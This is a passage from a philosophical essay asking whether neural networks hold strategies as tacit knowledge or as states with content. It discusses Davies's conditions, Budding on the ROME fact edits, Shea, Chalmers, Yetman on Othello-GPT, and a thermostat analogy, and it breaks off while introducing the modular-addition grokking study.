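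The same approach works for the two equivalent overlap procedures. One looks up each word of the hypothesis in the premise, and the other compares the word count for the premise with the count for both sentences together. If we add one to the premise count in a system that compares counts, it will reject every pair it used to accept and accept every pair in which exactly one word of the hypothesis is missing from the premise. The word-by-word procedure never computes this count, so it contains nothing we could change in the same way. So there is a fact about which procedure a system uses, and an experiment could reveal it.

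This seems a good answer to Quine. He doubted that there was anything for a linguist to be right or wrong about beyond which sentences speakers accept, but a linguist can also be right or wrong about what causes speakers' understanding. This doesn't guarantee that we can always find the right experiment, or that only one rule will fit the causal structure we find.

### Losing sentences in rows

But evidence from loss can mislead. Davies imagined a speaker who has the list theory written out in an inner language. As *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* recounts, the speaker keeps the 100 entries in a memory with ten rows and ten columns, and two kinds of nutrient feed the cells. We can suppose one kind flows along the rows and the other along the columns. If the supply to one row fails, the speaker loses all ten sentences that contain a certain name. The word theory predicts exactly this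 pattern of loss, even though the speaker has only a list.

Davies thought the problem was that the nutrient supply isn't sensitive to the information in the cells. This matters when a name's meaning changes. If "John" comes to stand for a different person, a speaker with an axiom for "John" can correct it once and then understand all ten sentences that use the name. The speaker with the list has to correct ten entries, because the nutrient supply can empty a row but can't rewrite it.

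The essay asks why nobody could invent a similar story for revision. Such a story might involve machinery that, when one entry changes, rewrites the other nine in the row to match. To do this for any person that "John" might come to stand for, the machinery would have to take the new person's identity from the changed entry and use it in the rest. It is then hard to see what this speaker lacks that a speaker with an axiom for "John" has. The case looks more like an unusual way of having the word theory than a counterexample.

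The essay also raises a more general doubt, which this reply doesn't remove. Davies gave no full account of what information is, or of what makes a causal process informational rather than merely causal.

The nutrient case suggests that, in experiments on networks, breaking a behavior is weaker evidence than changing it. If researchers delete a group of units and the network stops answering questions about Paris, those units may have held information about Paris, or they may only have kept some signal strong enough for later layers to use. Researchers learn more from an intervention that makes the network give new answers to all those questions, with the answers they predicted.

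### Davies's three conditions

In 1990 Davies set out three conditions that a neural network must meet to have tacit knowledge of a rule. Budding explains them with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

Under the condition of semantic description, the network's inputs and outputs must represent something. Davies doesn't explain what that requires. Budding thinks language models meet the condition because their inputs and outputs are words, which refer to things by convention.

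The main condition is causal systematicity. When several input-output transitions follow a common pattern, Davies asks whether some component of the system "operates as a causal common factor to mediate those several transitions". In the toy network, one process should produce "Paris" for every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and another should produce "Berlin" for every prompt about the Brandenburg Gate. A network that had memorised its prompts one by one would have a separate process for each. Systematicity is relative to a pattern, so a network can have a common factor for the Eiffel Tower prompts and none for the Brandenburg Gate prompts.

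Davies's third condition is syntactic structure. "Syntactic" here refers to the physical properties of an input that determine its effects, not to grammar. Inputs of the same type must share a property that the network can detect and that sends them all to the same mechanism. In a coin sorter, for example, all coins of the same value have the same diameter, which makes them fall through the same hole.

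The hand-built overlap network meets all three conditions if we read its inputs as facts about words. When no word is missing from the premise, every input unit is zero, whatever the sentences are about, and the same output unit produces the answer.

Davies thought that networks with distributed representation, where many units together stand for each thing, fail the third condition. A word's activation pattern in such a network can vary with its context. The pattern for "coffee" may differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", and there may be no pattern that all inputs about coffee share. Without a shared pattern, nothing ensures that those inputs go through the same mechanism. Davies concluded that without syntactic structure these networks can't have causal systematicity, and so can't have tacit knowledge.

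This conclusion oddly groups a distributed network with a look-up machine, even though the network can often handle sentences that are new to it and the machine can't. The lack of a shared pattern also doesn't establish the lack of a common mechanism. If we raise the constant in the hand-built network to 1.5, so that it accepts one missing word, it answers "follows" when only the first word is missing and when only the second is. No input unit is active in both cases, but the same output unit produces both answers. Davies could reply that these inputs do share a property, since each has one missing word. But then the different patterns for "coffee" might also share a property of that less obvious kind.

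### Explanations that locate a rule

If a network has a strategy only when it has a causal common factor, we need evidence about the network's internals to explain its behavior by a strategy. Lam (2022), in *Explanations in AI as Claims of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that every explanation of an AI system expresses a rule, and that if we locate the rule inside the system, we can take the system to know it tacitly.

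Many popular methods of explanation don't do this. LIME, for example, makes many small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. It might show that a network answered "follows" mainly because of certain shared words. But LIME uses only inputs and outputs, so it can't distinguish the look-up machine from the hand-built network. Lam says that such methods support their explanations only statistically, and concludes that only methods like Chris Olah's, which look for interpretable components inside a network, can establish tacit knowledge.

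This seems right about LIME, but finding an interpretable component isn't quite enough. A network might contain a unit whose activation rises and falls with the number of shared words, even though no later layer uses it. Davies's second condition rules out such a unit, because it requires a causal common factor to mediate the answers. Researchers therefore have to change the component and see whether the answers change as the rule predicts. As Budding points out, Lam also doesn't show that neural networks can have tacit knowledge at all.

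### Closeness instead of a shared property

Budding accepts Davies's first two conditions but thinks the third, which requires inputs of the same type to share an identical property, is too strict for language models. Her version only requires the network to place inputs with similar meanings close together.

Here "close" refers to the distance between lists of numbers. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. A list of two numbers can be treated as a point on a map, and a longer list as a point in a space with more dimensions. Words with similar meanings usually get nearby points. Budding argues that this closeness lets the model recognise similar inputs and guides them towards similar processing, which is what Davies wanted the shared property to do.

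Some inputs may even meet Davies's original condition. Many language models start with the same list of numbers for a word fragment wherever it occurs, though some add a signal for its position, and bring in the context at later layers. Prompts that contain the words "Eiffel Tower" therefore enter the network with almost the same numbers for those words. Budding needs the weaker condition for prompts that refer to the tower without naming it, and for later layers, where the context has made the patterns for the name differ.

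Closeness alone can't ensure that inputs go to the same mechanism. A unit that receives two numbers and becomes active if the first is above 0.5 responds differently to the points (0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0), which are only 0.2 apart. It responds the same way to (0.6, 0) and (0.6, 5), which are 5 apart, because they fall on the same side of its boundary. Closeness is also a matter of degree. In a long series of inputs, each may be close to the next even though the first and last are far apart, so closeness doesn't sort inputs into types the way diameter sorts coins.

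We can repair Budding's condition by counting falling on the same side of a boundary as a shared property. Inputs can share this property even if their patterns of activation are all different, and the patterns for "coffee" might do so. But if we allow boundaries of any shape, we can draw one around any collection of inputs, including all those for which the look-up machine outputs "follows". The boundary matters only if some mechanism in the network responds in the same way to everything inside it, which is what causal systematicity already requires.

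The weaker condition therefore adds little, and Budding's case depends mainly on whether language models have causal common factors. She acknowledges that it is hard to confirm that similar inputs go through identical pathways, and relies on indirect evidence from experiments that change something inside a model.

Similarity in meaning also helps more with facts than with strategies like the overlap rule. Prompts about the location of the Eiffel Tower have similar meanings, but the overlap rule covers sentence pairs about judges and actors as well as pairs about doctors and trains, which have hardly any meaning in common. Replacing "judge" with "banker" in one sentence of a pair may change its meaning only a little and still change the rule's answer. If a network uses the overlap rule, it probably has to group together, at some later layer, all the pairs in which no word is missing. Whether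 it does depends on how it compares the two sentences, and we can learn little about that from how similar their words are in meaning.

### Changing what a model says about the Eiffel Tower

Budding's main evidence comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, a 2022 paper in which Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find and change individual facts in language models. The models she discusses are stacks of blocks, each with two kinds of layer. An attention layer lets the model draw on earlier words in the text. The other, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), is a small network of ordinary units.

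Meng and colleagues first looked for the activations that mattered for a particular fact. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and corrupted its activations so that it no longer predicted "Paris". Then they restored the original activations in one place after another until the model predicted "Paris" again. This method, called causal tracing, pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the model.

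They suggested that these layers work somewhat like a store of keys and values. The key is an activation pattern that represents the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and the value is a pattern that carries information about it, such as its location. To test this, they used a method they called rank-one model editing (ROME) to change the weights of an MLP layer so that the key for the Eiffel Tower would produce a value for Rome.

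A simplified version shows how such an edit works. Let $W$ be a table of weights that turns a key $k$ into a value $v = Wk$. To make $k$ produce a new value $v^*$, we can replace $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - v)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

Then $W'k = v^*$, as we wanted. For any other key $q$, the result is

$$W'q = Wq + \frac{k^{\top}q}{k^{\top}k}\,(v^* - v)$$

so the effect of the edit depends on how far $q$ points in the same direction as $k$. Suppose all keys have the same length. A paraphrase whose key has a similarity of 0.9 to the original gets 90% of the change, and a key at right angles to the original gets none. In this simplified version, closeness between keys has a definite causal role. It determines how much of one edit carries over to another input, which is a matter of degree.

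Meng and colleagues evaluated their edits on generalisation, the extent to which an edit also changes answers to other prompts about the same fact, and specificity, the extent to which it leaves unrelated answers alone. If an edit had changed a perfect causal common factor, both would be 100%. Budding reports that generalisation was high and specificity relatively high, but neither was perfect. The effects could go beyond paraphrases. In one of her examples, after an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, the model describes a walk to the tower that passes the Brandenburg Gate.

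These results also bear on Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument that a network like theirs has no separate beliefs because every weight helps store many propositions. In the simplified version, an edit changes every weight in the table, unless some entries in $k$ or $v^* - v$ are zero, but it has little effect on keys that point in very different directions from $k$. A change can therefore be spread over many weights and still affect mainly one fact. This casts doubt on the inference from "spread out" to "not separate", although edits with imperfect specificity don't establish that there is a hidden discrete code of the kind Ramsey and colleagues allowed for.

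The results show less clearly where the model had stored the original fact. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues replicated the experiments and found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places causal tracing had identified. They concluded that tracing a fact to a particular layer might not reveal the best place to edit it. Budding adds that causal tracing may therefore not be a reliable way to find causal common factors.

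This is less surprising if we think of an edit as adding something to a signal on its way through the model. Suppose all prompts about the tower pass through layers 5, 10 and 15, and the model normally retrieves "Paris" at layer 10. A strong enough edit at layer 15 could still replace "Paris" with "Rome" in all the answers. That would show that the prompts take a similar form at layer 15, but not that the model normally retrieves "Paris" there.

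Hase and colleagues' finding doesn't rule out a causal common factor, because Davies's definition doesn't require the factor to occupy a single layer. Budding suggests that the factor might extend over several layers, or that different layers might do similar work. If the layers work in sequence, disabling any of them should disrupt all the answers about the tower's location, and we could reasonably treat the whole sequence as one mechanism. If the layers hold spare copies of the fact, disabling one may change nothing. The copies might still count as a common factor if something kept them in agreement. But if we had to correct each copy separately, the model would be more like the look-up machine.

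We also need to know what the common factor affects. In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", Meng and colleagues edited the value at the last word of the subject, "Tower". A model that reads from left to right has the same key at that word whether the rest of the prompt is about the tower's location or its height. The edited value will therefore affect both kinds of prompt, unless later layers can separate what it carries about location from what it carries about height. An edit that moved the tower to Rome without changing its height would be better evidence of a mechanism for its location than one that only generalised to paraphrases. Changes to other facts about the tower would suggest that the edit had altered something more like the model's general picture of the tower.

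Budding also urges caution because the same units in a network often take part in several processes. An edit meant for one fact can then affect others, or even make the network lose associations it learned earlier. Imperfect specificity may mean that the edit missed the common factor or that the network's common factors overlap. If they overlap a great deal, it is less clear that the network has one mechanism for each fact.

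These results also come from old models. The experiments that Budding analyses used GPT-J, a 2021 model that she describes as an early type of language model. She thinks it reasonable to expect tacit knowledge in newer models too, because they perform better. But better performance is primarily evidence that a model conforms to more of the right rules. Success with sentences the model has never encountered is evidence against pure memorisation, but it leaves open which mechanisms are at work and how many inputs each one serves. Researchers have to examine a current model directly to find out whether it has a causal common factor for a fact or a strategy.

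### Real causes that may not be cognitive

Suppose researchers found a single mechanism behind all of a network's answers about word overlap, and changing it altered those answers exactly as they predicted. Someone could accept all this and still deny that the network knows or assumes anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* raises the same doubt about speakers and grammar. A cyclist can keep her balance round a corner without knowing the equations that describe her motion, so we may wonder why a speaker has to know the principles that describe her language.

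The cyclist isn't a serious problem for the causal-structure view. Like a falling stone, she conforms to the equations, but we have no reason to think she contains a separate mechanism for each part of them.

The coin sorter is a harder case because it seems to meet all three of Davies's conditions. Coins have values by convention, as words have meanings, and we can label the trays with those values. Coins of the same value share a diameter and fall through the same hole. If someone makes the hole for ten-cent coins too large, every coin of the next size up will land in the ten-cent tray, which is the effect an intervention should have. Yet hardly anyone would say that the sorter knows what coins are worth. A defender of Davies could insist on a stricter account of what it takes for an input to represent something, but would have to provide that account.

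*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that tacit knowledge isn't a form of knowledge at all. If people explicitly knew the list theory or the word theory, it would matter which one they knew, so the idea of tacit knowledge would have a problem if nothing could decide between the theories. Evans and Davies solved that problem by looking at learning, loss and revision. But their solution only removes one objection to calling the speaker's state knowledge, and gives no positive reason to call it that. The speaker need not grasp the axioms, and her relation to them has no connection with reasons, justification or concepts. Evans himself sharply distinguished tacit knowledge from belief.

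The essay also reports Wright's narrower objection that the match between a theory and a speaker's causal structure might show only that she is sensitive to the forms of words, not that any of her states concern what words refer to. A theorist could describe the structure entirely in terms of word forms and connect it to meaning separately. Alexander Miller replied that a theory is a theory of meaning if we judge it by whether it yields the right meanings, whatever terms it uses. This is a fair point about what makes something a theory of meaning, but it is less help in deciding whether the speaker's own states have meanings, since we could also judge a theory of the coin sorter by whether it yields the right values.

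Budding sets aside the dispute over the word "knowledge" because she is interested in the causal explanation of what language models do. This is reasonable, and the causal explanation is enough for many purposes. A researcher repairing a network that relies on word overlap needs to know which mechanism to change, but does not need to decide whether it counts as cognitive.

The seriousness of the objection also depends on the words we use to describe the strategy. We can naturally and truthfully say that a coin sorter uses diameter, or relies on it, and in the same sense a network with the right mechanism would use word overlap. It is much less natural to say that the sorter assumes that coins of the same size have the same value. If a metal disc of the right size lands in the ten-cent tray, we can say that the sorter mistook it for a coin, or only that the disc fitted the hole. The causal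 structure is the same under both descriptions, so we can't determine from it alone whether the sorter made a mistake.

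## The case that the network holds a strategy as a state with content

When we say that the coin sorter mistook a metal disc for a ten-cent coin, we imply that some state of the sorter falsely represented the disc as worth ten cents. This adds a content to our description of the sorter's causes, and the content view adds something similar to the causal structure of a network. On this view, a network that assumes the overlap rule has a state with the content that a premise entails any hypothesis whose words all appear in it. Because this content is false, the network is wrong, and not just different from us, when it infers "The actor paid the judge" from "The actor was paid by the judge".

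A person can assume that it will rain, hope that it will, or suppose so for the sake of argument, and she will act differently in each case even though the content is the same. So to show that a network assumes the overlap rule, we would have to find a state with that content and also show that the network answers as though the rule were true.

### Fodor, Chomsky and Chalmers

In Fodor's account, an inner sentence provides the content of an attitude, and how the system computes with that sentence determines which attitude it is. A network would assume the overlap rule if it contained something that worked as a sentence stating the rule and played the role of a belief in its reasoning. Fodor's reply to the chess example implies that if the rule is only built into how the network operates, the network follows it without believing it.

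In *Rules and Representations* (1980), Chomsky used the word "cognize" for a speaker's relation to her grammar. Cognizing is like knowing, except that the speaker need not be aware of what she cognizes or able to justify it. Chomsky also denied that cognizing is just an ability. Someone who can't speak after an injury may recover without learning the language again, which suggests that she kept something while the ability was gone. Similarly, a network can't answer anything if we disconnect its output layer, but it answers as before once we reconnect the layer, without new training. But a coin sorter with a blocked chute also works again once somebody clears it, so a state can outlast an ability without being cognitive.

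Grammar also differs from the overlap rule in how it relates to what it describes. For Chomsky, a speaker's language is whatever her internal grammar makes it, so it is hard to see how the grammar could be false of that language. The overlap rule can be false, because whether one sentence follows from another doesn't depend on the network. In this respect, a strategy resembles an ordinary belief more than a cognized grammar does.

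Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes interpreting AI systems in terms of "generalized propositional attitudes". These include beliefs and desires, but also states such as a mouse's map of its surroundings, which can be accurate or inaccurate although it isn't built like a sentence. They don't require an inner language, or even a mind. Chalmers suggests that a network's activations would encode active attitudes, such as a current judgment, and its weights would encode lasting ones. The overlap network's judgment that a particular hypothesis follows would then be in its activations, and its assumption about shared words would be in its weights.

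Chalmers thinks that if a system stably gives the same wrong answer, this suggests a false belief. The overlap network's answers about actors and judges are stable and wrong, but each is a judgment about one pair of sentences, and it takes a further argument to show that one false assumption lies behind them all. It can take very little for a system to have a lasting attitude. As Chalmers notes, a system that believes one thing arguably also believes, in the dispositional sense, that either this thing or any other you name is true. Nobody would look for a separate state in the weights for each of these beliefs.

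### Moving from "dog" to "barks"

Another difficulty with finding the overlap assumption in the weights is that most of the evidence about content in networks concerns activations. For example, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) argues that a language model's activations have truth conditions. But a strategy has to last from one input to the next, so it can't be just an activation.

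Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, describes a basic trained network as a large set of dispositions to move from one content to another. A pattern of activation across a layer represents something, such as an arrangement of edges, and the weights turn this pattern into one that represents something else, such as a shape. Shea's claim is about these patterns rather than the individual units, which all multiply and add in the same way.

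Shea calls a step "faithful to content" when its output is true, or likely to be true, if its input is. A step is content-specific if it is faithful only because of the particular contents involved. For example, a person may be disposed to go directly from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks", without using a premise that dogs bark. This usually works, but only because dogs do bark. By contrast, the inference from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" would be just as good if it were about robins. Shea called such steps "non-content-specific", and *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, a commentary on his later work, quotes him using the term "content-general".

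A content-specific step can still serve many inputs. The step from "dog" to "barks" works for Fido, Rex and any dog that is new to the system, but it doesn't apply to other subjects. A system that is, in Shea's words, "wired up to assume that dogs bark" may contain no assumption about whether parrots fly.

The overlap rule seems to combine both kinds of step. Checking whether each word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise is content-general, because the check is the same for "judge" as for "banker". Inferring from "no word is missing" that "the hypothesis follows" is content-specific, because it works only to the extent that sentences with shared words agree. A network could check the words perfectly and still be wrong about what follows, so any false assumption it makes is in the second step.

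Shea treats the question of which steps in a network are content-specific and which are more general as an empirical one. He cites evidence that image-classifying networks go from particular arrangements of edges to particular shapes, which suggests content-specific steps. Some components of language models do more general work, such as picking out the object of a sentence, whatever it is.

### Whether the step carries an assumption

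Suppose a network is disposed to move from representing something as F to representing it as G. Shea's account implies that the network thereby holds the information that Fs are Gs, or at least tend to be. He calls such information implicit, because no pattern of activation stands for it and the network can use it only by making that move. In his view, the network records what its environment was like by having this disposition rather than another.

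This partly answers William Ramsey's objection that the weights are mere dispositions, like the solubility of sugar. Solubility has no content to inherit from the states it connects, because being wet and being dissolved are not about anything. The network's disposition connects two states that do represent things, if accounts like Goldstein and Levinstein's are right about activations. If the first state is true of something and the second is false of it, the step between them has introduced an error.

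But not every step between contents carries an assumption. Thinking of salt may make someone think of pepper, but she doesn't assume that salt is pepper. A step carries an assumption only if it goes from taking something to be F to taking the same thing to be G. Even then, the disposition to take that step may not settle whether the system assumes that all Fs are Gs, that most are, or that the ones around here are.

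A system that has the assumption only as a disposition can also do less with it. Someone who believes that dogs bark can conclude that Felix, who never barks, isn't a dog. A network with a step from "dog" to "barks" can't draw this conclusion unless it has another step from "never barks" to "not a dog". So we can say that the network assumes that dogs bark, as long as we don't expect it to draw every conclusion that a person with that belief could draw.

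Lewis Carroll's story "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) shows that a system can't store every rule it follows as a premise, which weakens the objection that a real assumption has to be a stored premise. The Tortoise accepts the two premises of a simple geometrical proof but not the conclusion. Achilles therefore asks him to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion is true. The Tortoise accepts this too but still not the conclusion, so Achilles has to add a fourth premise, and so on forever. A machine with "Fido is a dog" and "Dogs bark" in its memory would get stuck in the same way if it could only look up further premises about what follows from what, because at some point it has to draw the conclusion that Fido barks.

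The regress supports Fodor's claim that some rules must be built in. It also means we can't dismiss the overlap rule just because a network hasn't stored it. But "Dogs bark" could still be a stored premise, as long as the rule for applying it isn't stored as a premise too. The regress leaves open whether a system implicitly assumes the rules it follows but doesn't store. Shea's account at least doesn't restart the regress, because an implicit assumption is just a disposition to make the step, and needs no further rule to apply it.

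### The argument from generality and error

A more direct argument for the content view starts from two features that strategies seem to have:

1. A strategy accounts for a network's answers to many inputs, including some that were not in its training data.
2. A list of responses supplies no answer to an input that isn't on the list, so a network with a strategy has more than a list of responses.
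3. A strategy can be wrong about the world, as the overlap rule is wrong about which sentences follow from which.
4. A redescription of a network's behaviour can be wrong only about the behaviour, so a strategy is more than a redescription.
5. Therefore, when we correctly attribute a strategy to a network, we report a state of the network that serves many inputs and has a content.

A network's ability to handle new inputs is a reason to believe that it applies a common mechanism to them, which the causal-structure view already accepts. It doesn't show that the network holds a state with content. A coin sorter can also handle coins it has never sorted before, without a list of coins.

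The claim about redescription is also questionable. "The network answers as if sentences with the same words agreed in meaning" redescribes behaviour and may be entirely accurate, even though it mentions a false claim. Someone who holds the convenience view can say that the false claim is only part of the theorist's comparison. The argument therefore works only if the network itself is wrong, by some standard that applies to it and not only to us.

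The two features are more persuasive together than separately. Suppose a network wrongly accepts 300 hypotheses, all of which reverse who did what to whom. A look-up table with 300 wrong entries could produce the same answers, but independent entries all going wrong in the same way would be a strange coincidence. A single state that makes the network answer "follows" when the sentences share words would explain all the errors, and would also lead us to expect more of them with new sentences. This is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how well other explanations account for the errors, and on whether real networks use one strategy for so many inputs, which is a question for experiments.

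### Yetman on look-up tables

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) tries to rule out the alternative that language models work as look-up tables. A table could in principle store any finite set of inputs and outputs, and language models have enough parameters to store very large ones. Several critics have described language models in roughly this way, as systems that stitch together or repeat patterns from their training text. Yetman replies that a table gives back only what somebody put in, so a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12.

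His first example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. The transcripts listed only moves, such as "A4, E6, B3", without describing the rules or the board. At its best, the model proposed legal moves 99.99% of the time. The researchers then retrained it on games that left out a quarter of the game tree, the branching set of all possible games. It still proposed legal moves 99.98% of the time when tested on ordinary games, many of which contained sequences that could not have been in its training data.

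In Yetman's other example, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model 60 pairs of colour codes and colour names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time. They then rotated the whole colour space, so that every code went with a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36%, compared with 13% when they paired codes and names at random. It still missed most of the colours, but a memorised list of colour codes would not have helped it after the rotation.

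These models are old, but Yetman needs only some cases that a table explains badly, and the Othello result seems to be one. He then considers a "fuzzy" table, which groups similar inputs. Suppose a translation program sorts English words by the pairs of letters they contain, and has learned that "kitten" is "chaton" in French. Given the new word "kitty", it matches "ki", "it" and "tt" to "kitten" and outputs "chaton" again. Yetman says the groups are themselves plausibly learned representations of features of the input, so a fuzzy table is not an alternative to representation.

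That reply is fair, but it sets a rather low standard for representation. "Kitchen" also shares the letter pairs "ki", "it" and "en" with "kitten", so if the program had no closer match, it would translate "kitchen" as "chaton" too. It would therefore handle new words and make predictable errors, as though it assumed that words with similar spellings have similar meanings. By the argument from generality and error, it has a state with that content. Some readers will accept this conclusion, and others will think the argument has gone wrong.

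Yetman's argument also works by elimination, but tables and representations may not be the only options. The coin sorter isn't a table of coins, and it's at least doubtful that it represents anything. We need an account of what representation requires before we can conclude that something has a representation because it isn't a table.

Yetman holds that four conditions are jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Some other philosophers also require that the state be able to misrepresent. Yetman leaves this condition out because, he argues, success and failure depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on whether it is accurate. For example,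 someone who holds a perfect map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost.

Arguments from error can fail here, because the overlap network may correctly represent that no word is missing and go wrong only in what it does next. In that case, its errors don't show that any of its activations up to that point is false, though they do fit Shea's suggestion that the false assumption is in the step between activations.

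### The thermostat objection

Suppose a thermostat controls the heating with a metal strip that bends as the room warms. The strip is badly fitted and always bends as far as it should in a room two degrees warmer, so when the dial is set to 20 degrees, the heating goes off at 18. The thermostat works across many temperatures, including ones it has never been exposed to, and makes the same two-degree error at all of them. If generality and error show that a network has an assumption, they seem to show that the thermostat assumes a certain bend means 20 degrees. Most people would find this hard to take seriously as a claim about cognition.

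Yetman's conditions don't exclude the thermostat. The bend carries information about the temperature, the device exploits it, this keeps the room steady even when somebody opens a window, and the strip is part of the mechanism. Nor does the faulty thermostat carry less information than a good one. In the sense that Yetman uses, the information that the bend $R$ carries about the temperature $T$ is

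$$I(R,T) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ measures how uncertain the temperature is and $H(T \mid R)$ measures how uncertain it remains once we know the bend. An error of exactly two degrees every time leaves both quantities as they were. To say that the thermostat is wrong, we have to appeal to something besides this information, such as what the dial is for.

Goldstein and Levinstein survey five conditions that philosophers have proposed for mental representation and argue that language models meet all of them. Much of their evidence comes from Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues trained probes, which are separate classifiers that take a network's activations as input, to identify whether each square was black, white or empty. The conditions also help compare networks with the thermostat.

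| Condition | Evidence that Goldstein and Levinstein cite | Does the thermostat meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states carry information about the world | Probes identified the squares in Othello-GPT with an error rate of 1.7% | Yes, because the bend varies with the temperature |
| These states help cause behaviour | Changing the represented board inside the model changed its moves | Yes, because bending the strip by hand switches the heating |
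| The states take part in familiar patterns of reasoning | Othello-GPT could pick out permissible moves even on boards that no legal game could reach | No |
| Relations among the states mirror relations in the world | Language models' colour terms are related in ways that resemble human judgments of similarity | To a small extent, because a warmer room bends the strip further |
| A selective process produced the states | Training favours weights that reduce error | Only through the choices of its makers |

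The thermostat does surprisingly well on these conditions. This suggests that if it lacks something cognitive, we should look at reasoning, or perhaps at how the thermostat came to be the way it is. Goldstein and Levinstein don't infer from these conditions that language models have beliefs, because they think beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and that the evidence that language models have such dispositions is inconclusive.

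Chalmers accepts the comparison. He thinks a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature and has the goal of reaching the one set on the dial, although it has no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. On this view, the argument from generality and error still holds, but its conclusion is modest, because a network's strategy is a real state with content in a sense that also applies to a thermostat's calibration.

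### What a network might have that a thermostat lacks

One argument for a stronger conclusion is that the network learned its strategy. Training examples shaped the network's weights, whereas nobody trained the thermostat, and its error is a failure to do what its maker wanted. On Fred Dretske's theory, as Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, what a state represents depends on the information it carried at the end of a learning period. If the state later occurs when things are different, it misrepresents them. This would let a network's answer be wrong by a standard that came from its own history, though saying exactly what content that history fixes remains a problem.

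But learning seems neither sufficient nor clearly necessary for a system to assume something. A thermostat that recalibrated itself every morning against a better thermometer would have learned its calibration, but it still wouldn't seem to assume anything. Conversely, someone could type in by hand the weights that another network reached by training. Both networks would give the same answers through the same internal computation. If only the trained one counted as assuming something, the assumption would make no difference to how it works now.

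Another reply is based on how the system uses the state. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, gives three marks of the kind of representation that theories of cognition usually aim to explain. The state is directed at something, the system's later operations are sensitive to what the state is about, and a mismatch with the world counts as a failure within the system's own organisation, not only for an outside observer. A thermostat lacks the third mark. If the room is too cold, we can tell that the reading is wrong, but the device registers no fault.

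This is a plausible way to separate thermostats from people, but it groups many networks with thermostats. Once training stops, a network that only sorts sentence pairs can accept "The actor paid the judge" a thousand times without anything in it marking the answers as mistaken. If an error has to count as one within the system's own organisation, such a network may have met that requirement only during training, and even then the labels came from the researchers. A system that checked and revised its answers would meet it better.

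The most useful reply for strategies seems to be that a network's states can have a richer organisation than a thermostat's. The bend of the thermostat's strip only switches the heating, and its effect depends on just one other state, the setting of the dial. In Othello-GPT, the effect of a state that represents one square as black depends on the other 63 squares, and changing that state can make some moves legal and others illegal. Yetman makes the related point that a representation should help to explain behaviour across a range of tasks, just as a map of Toronto explains how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre and between any other two points in the city.

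This difference is one of degree, and networks vary in where they fall. In the hand-built overlap network, the total of missing words affects only one answer, much as the bend in the thermostat affects only one switch. We can say that this network assumes the overlap rule in Chalmers's generalized sense, but not in a sense that distinguishes it from the thermostat. A larger network might use the same total for several purposes, and weight it differently depending on whether it had also detected a passive verb. Its assumption about shared words would then interact with other things it represented, which is much closer to what we mean by a person relying on an assumption.

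## Whether one strategy serves many inputs

Researchers have looked inside several trained networks and found that one uses a single procedure for nearly 13,000 sums, while others seem to get their answers from many narrower rules.

If a network uses the overlap rule, the causal-structure view implies that a shared component helps produce all the answers the rule covers, including answers to pairs from outside the training data. The content view implies something similar, because an assumption about shared words should affect every answer to which it is relevant. The pattern view implies nothing about the network's internals. The convenience view is compatible with any result, but many separate responses that merely looked like one rule would fit it best, since the rule would then exist only in the description.

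### Why success with new inputs is not enough

Testing a network on new inputs may not show whether it has one general rule or many narrow ones. Suppose it has learned fifty rules, one for each of fifty verbs. The rule for "paid" is to answer "follows" whenever the verb is "paid" and the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, and the other rules do the same for "thanked", "visited" and so on. As long as the test sentences use only these fifty verbs, the network will answer thousands of new pairs exactly as a network with the general overlap rule would. A fifty-first verb might reveal the difference, but researchers might not think to try one and might test new nouns instead.

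Fifty separate rules could all make the same mistake because the same regularity in the training data shaped each one separately. If shared words usually went with "follows" for every verb, the rules would resemble one another without having any part in common. The argument from generality and error relied on such a match seeming an odd coincidence.

Millière and Buckner describe the general difficulty using the terms interpolation and extrapolation. A system interpolates when it handles inputs similar enough to its training examples, and extrapolates when its training included few or no similar examples. For the network with fifty rules, handling a new noun is interpolation and handling a new verb is extrapolation, but both might be interpolation for a network with the general rule. We therefore can't classify the test until we know which similarities the network responds to, which is what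 we meant to learn from the test. Millière and Buckner conclude that good performance is only defeasible evidence of an underlying competence, and that researchers should also look for the internal causes of the performance.

### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Addition modulo 113 is addition on a clock whose hours run from 0 to 112. If a total reaches 113, we subtract 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on 30% of these pairs and kept the other 8,900 or so for testing. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, and this one had one attention layer and one MLP layer with 512 units.

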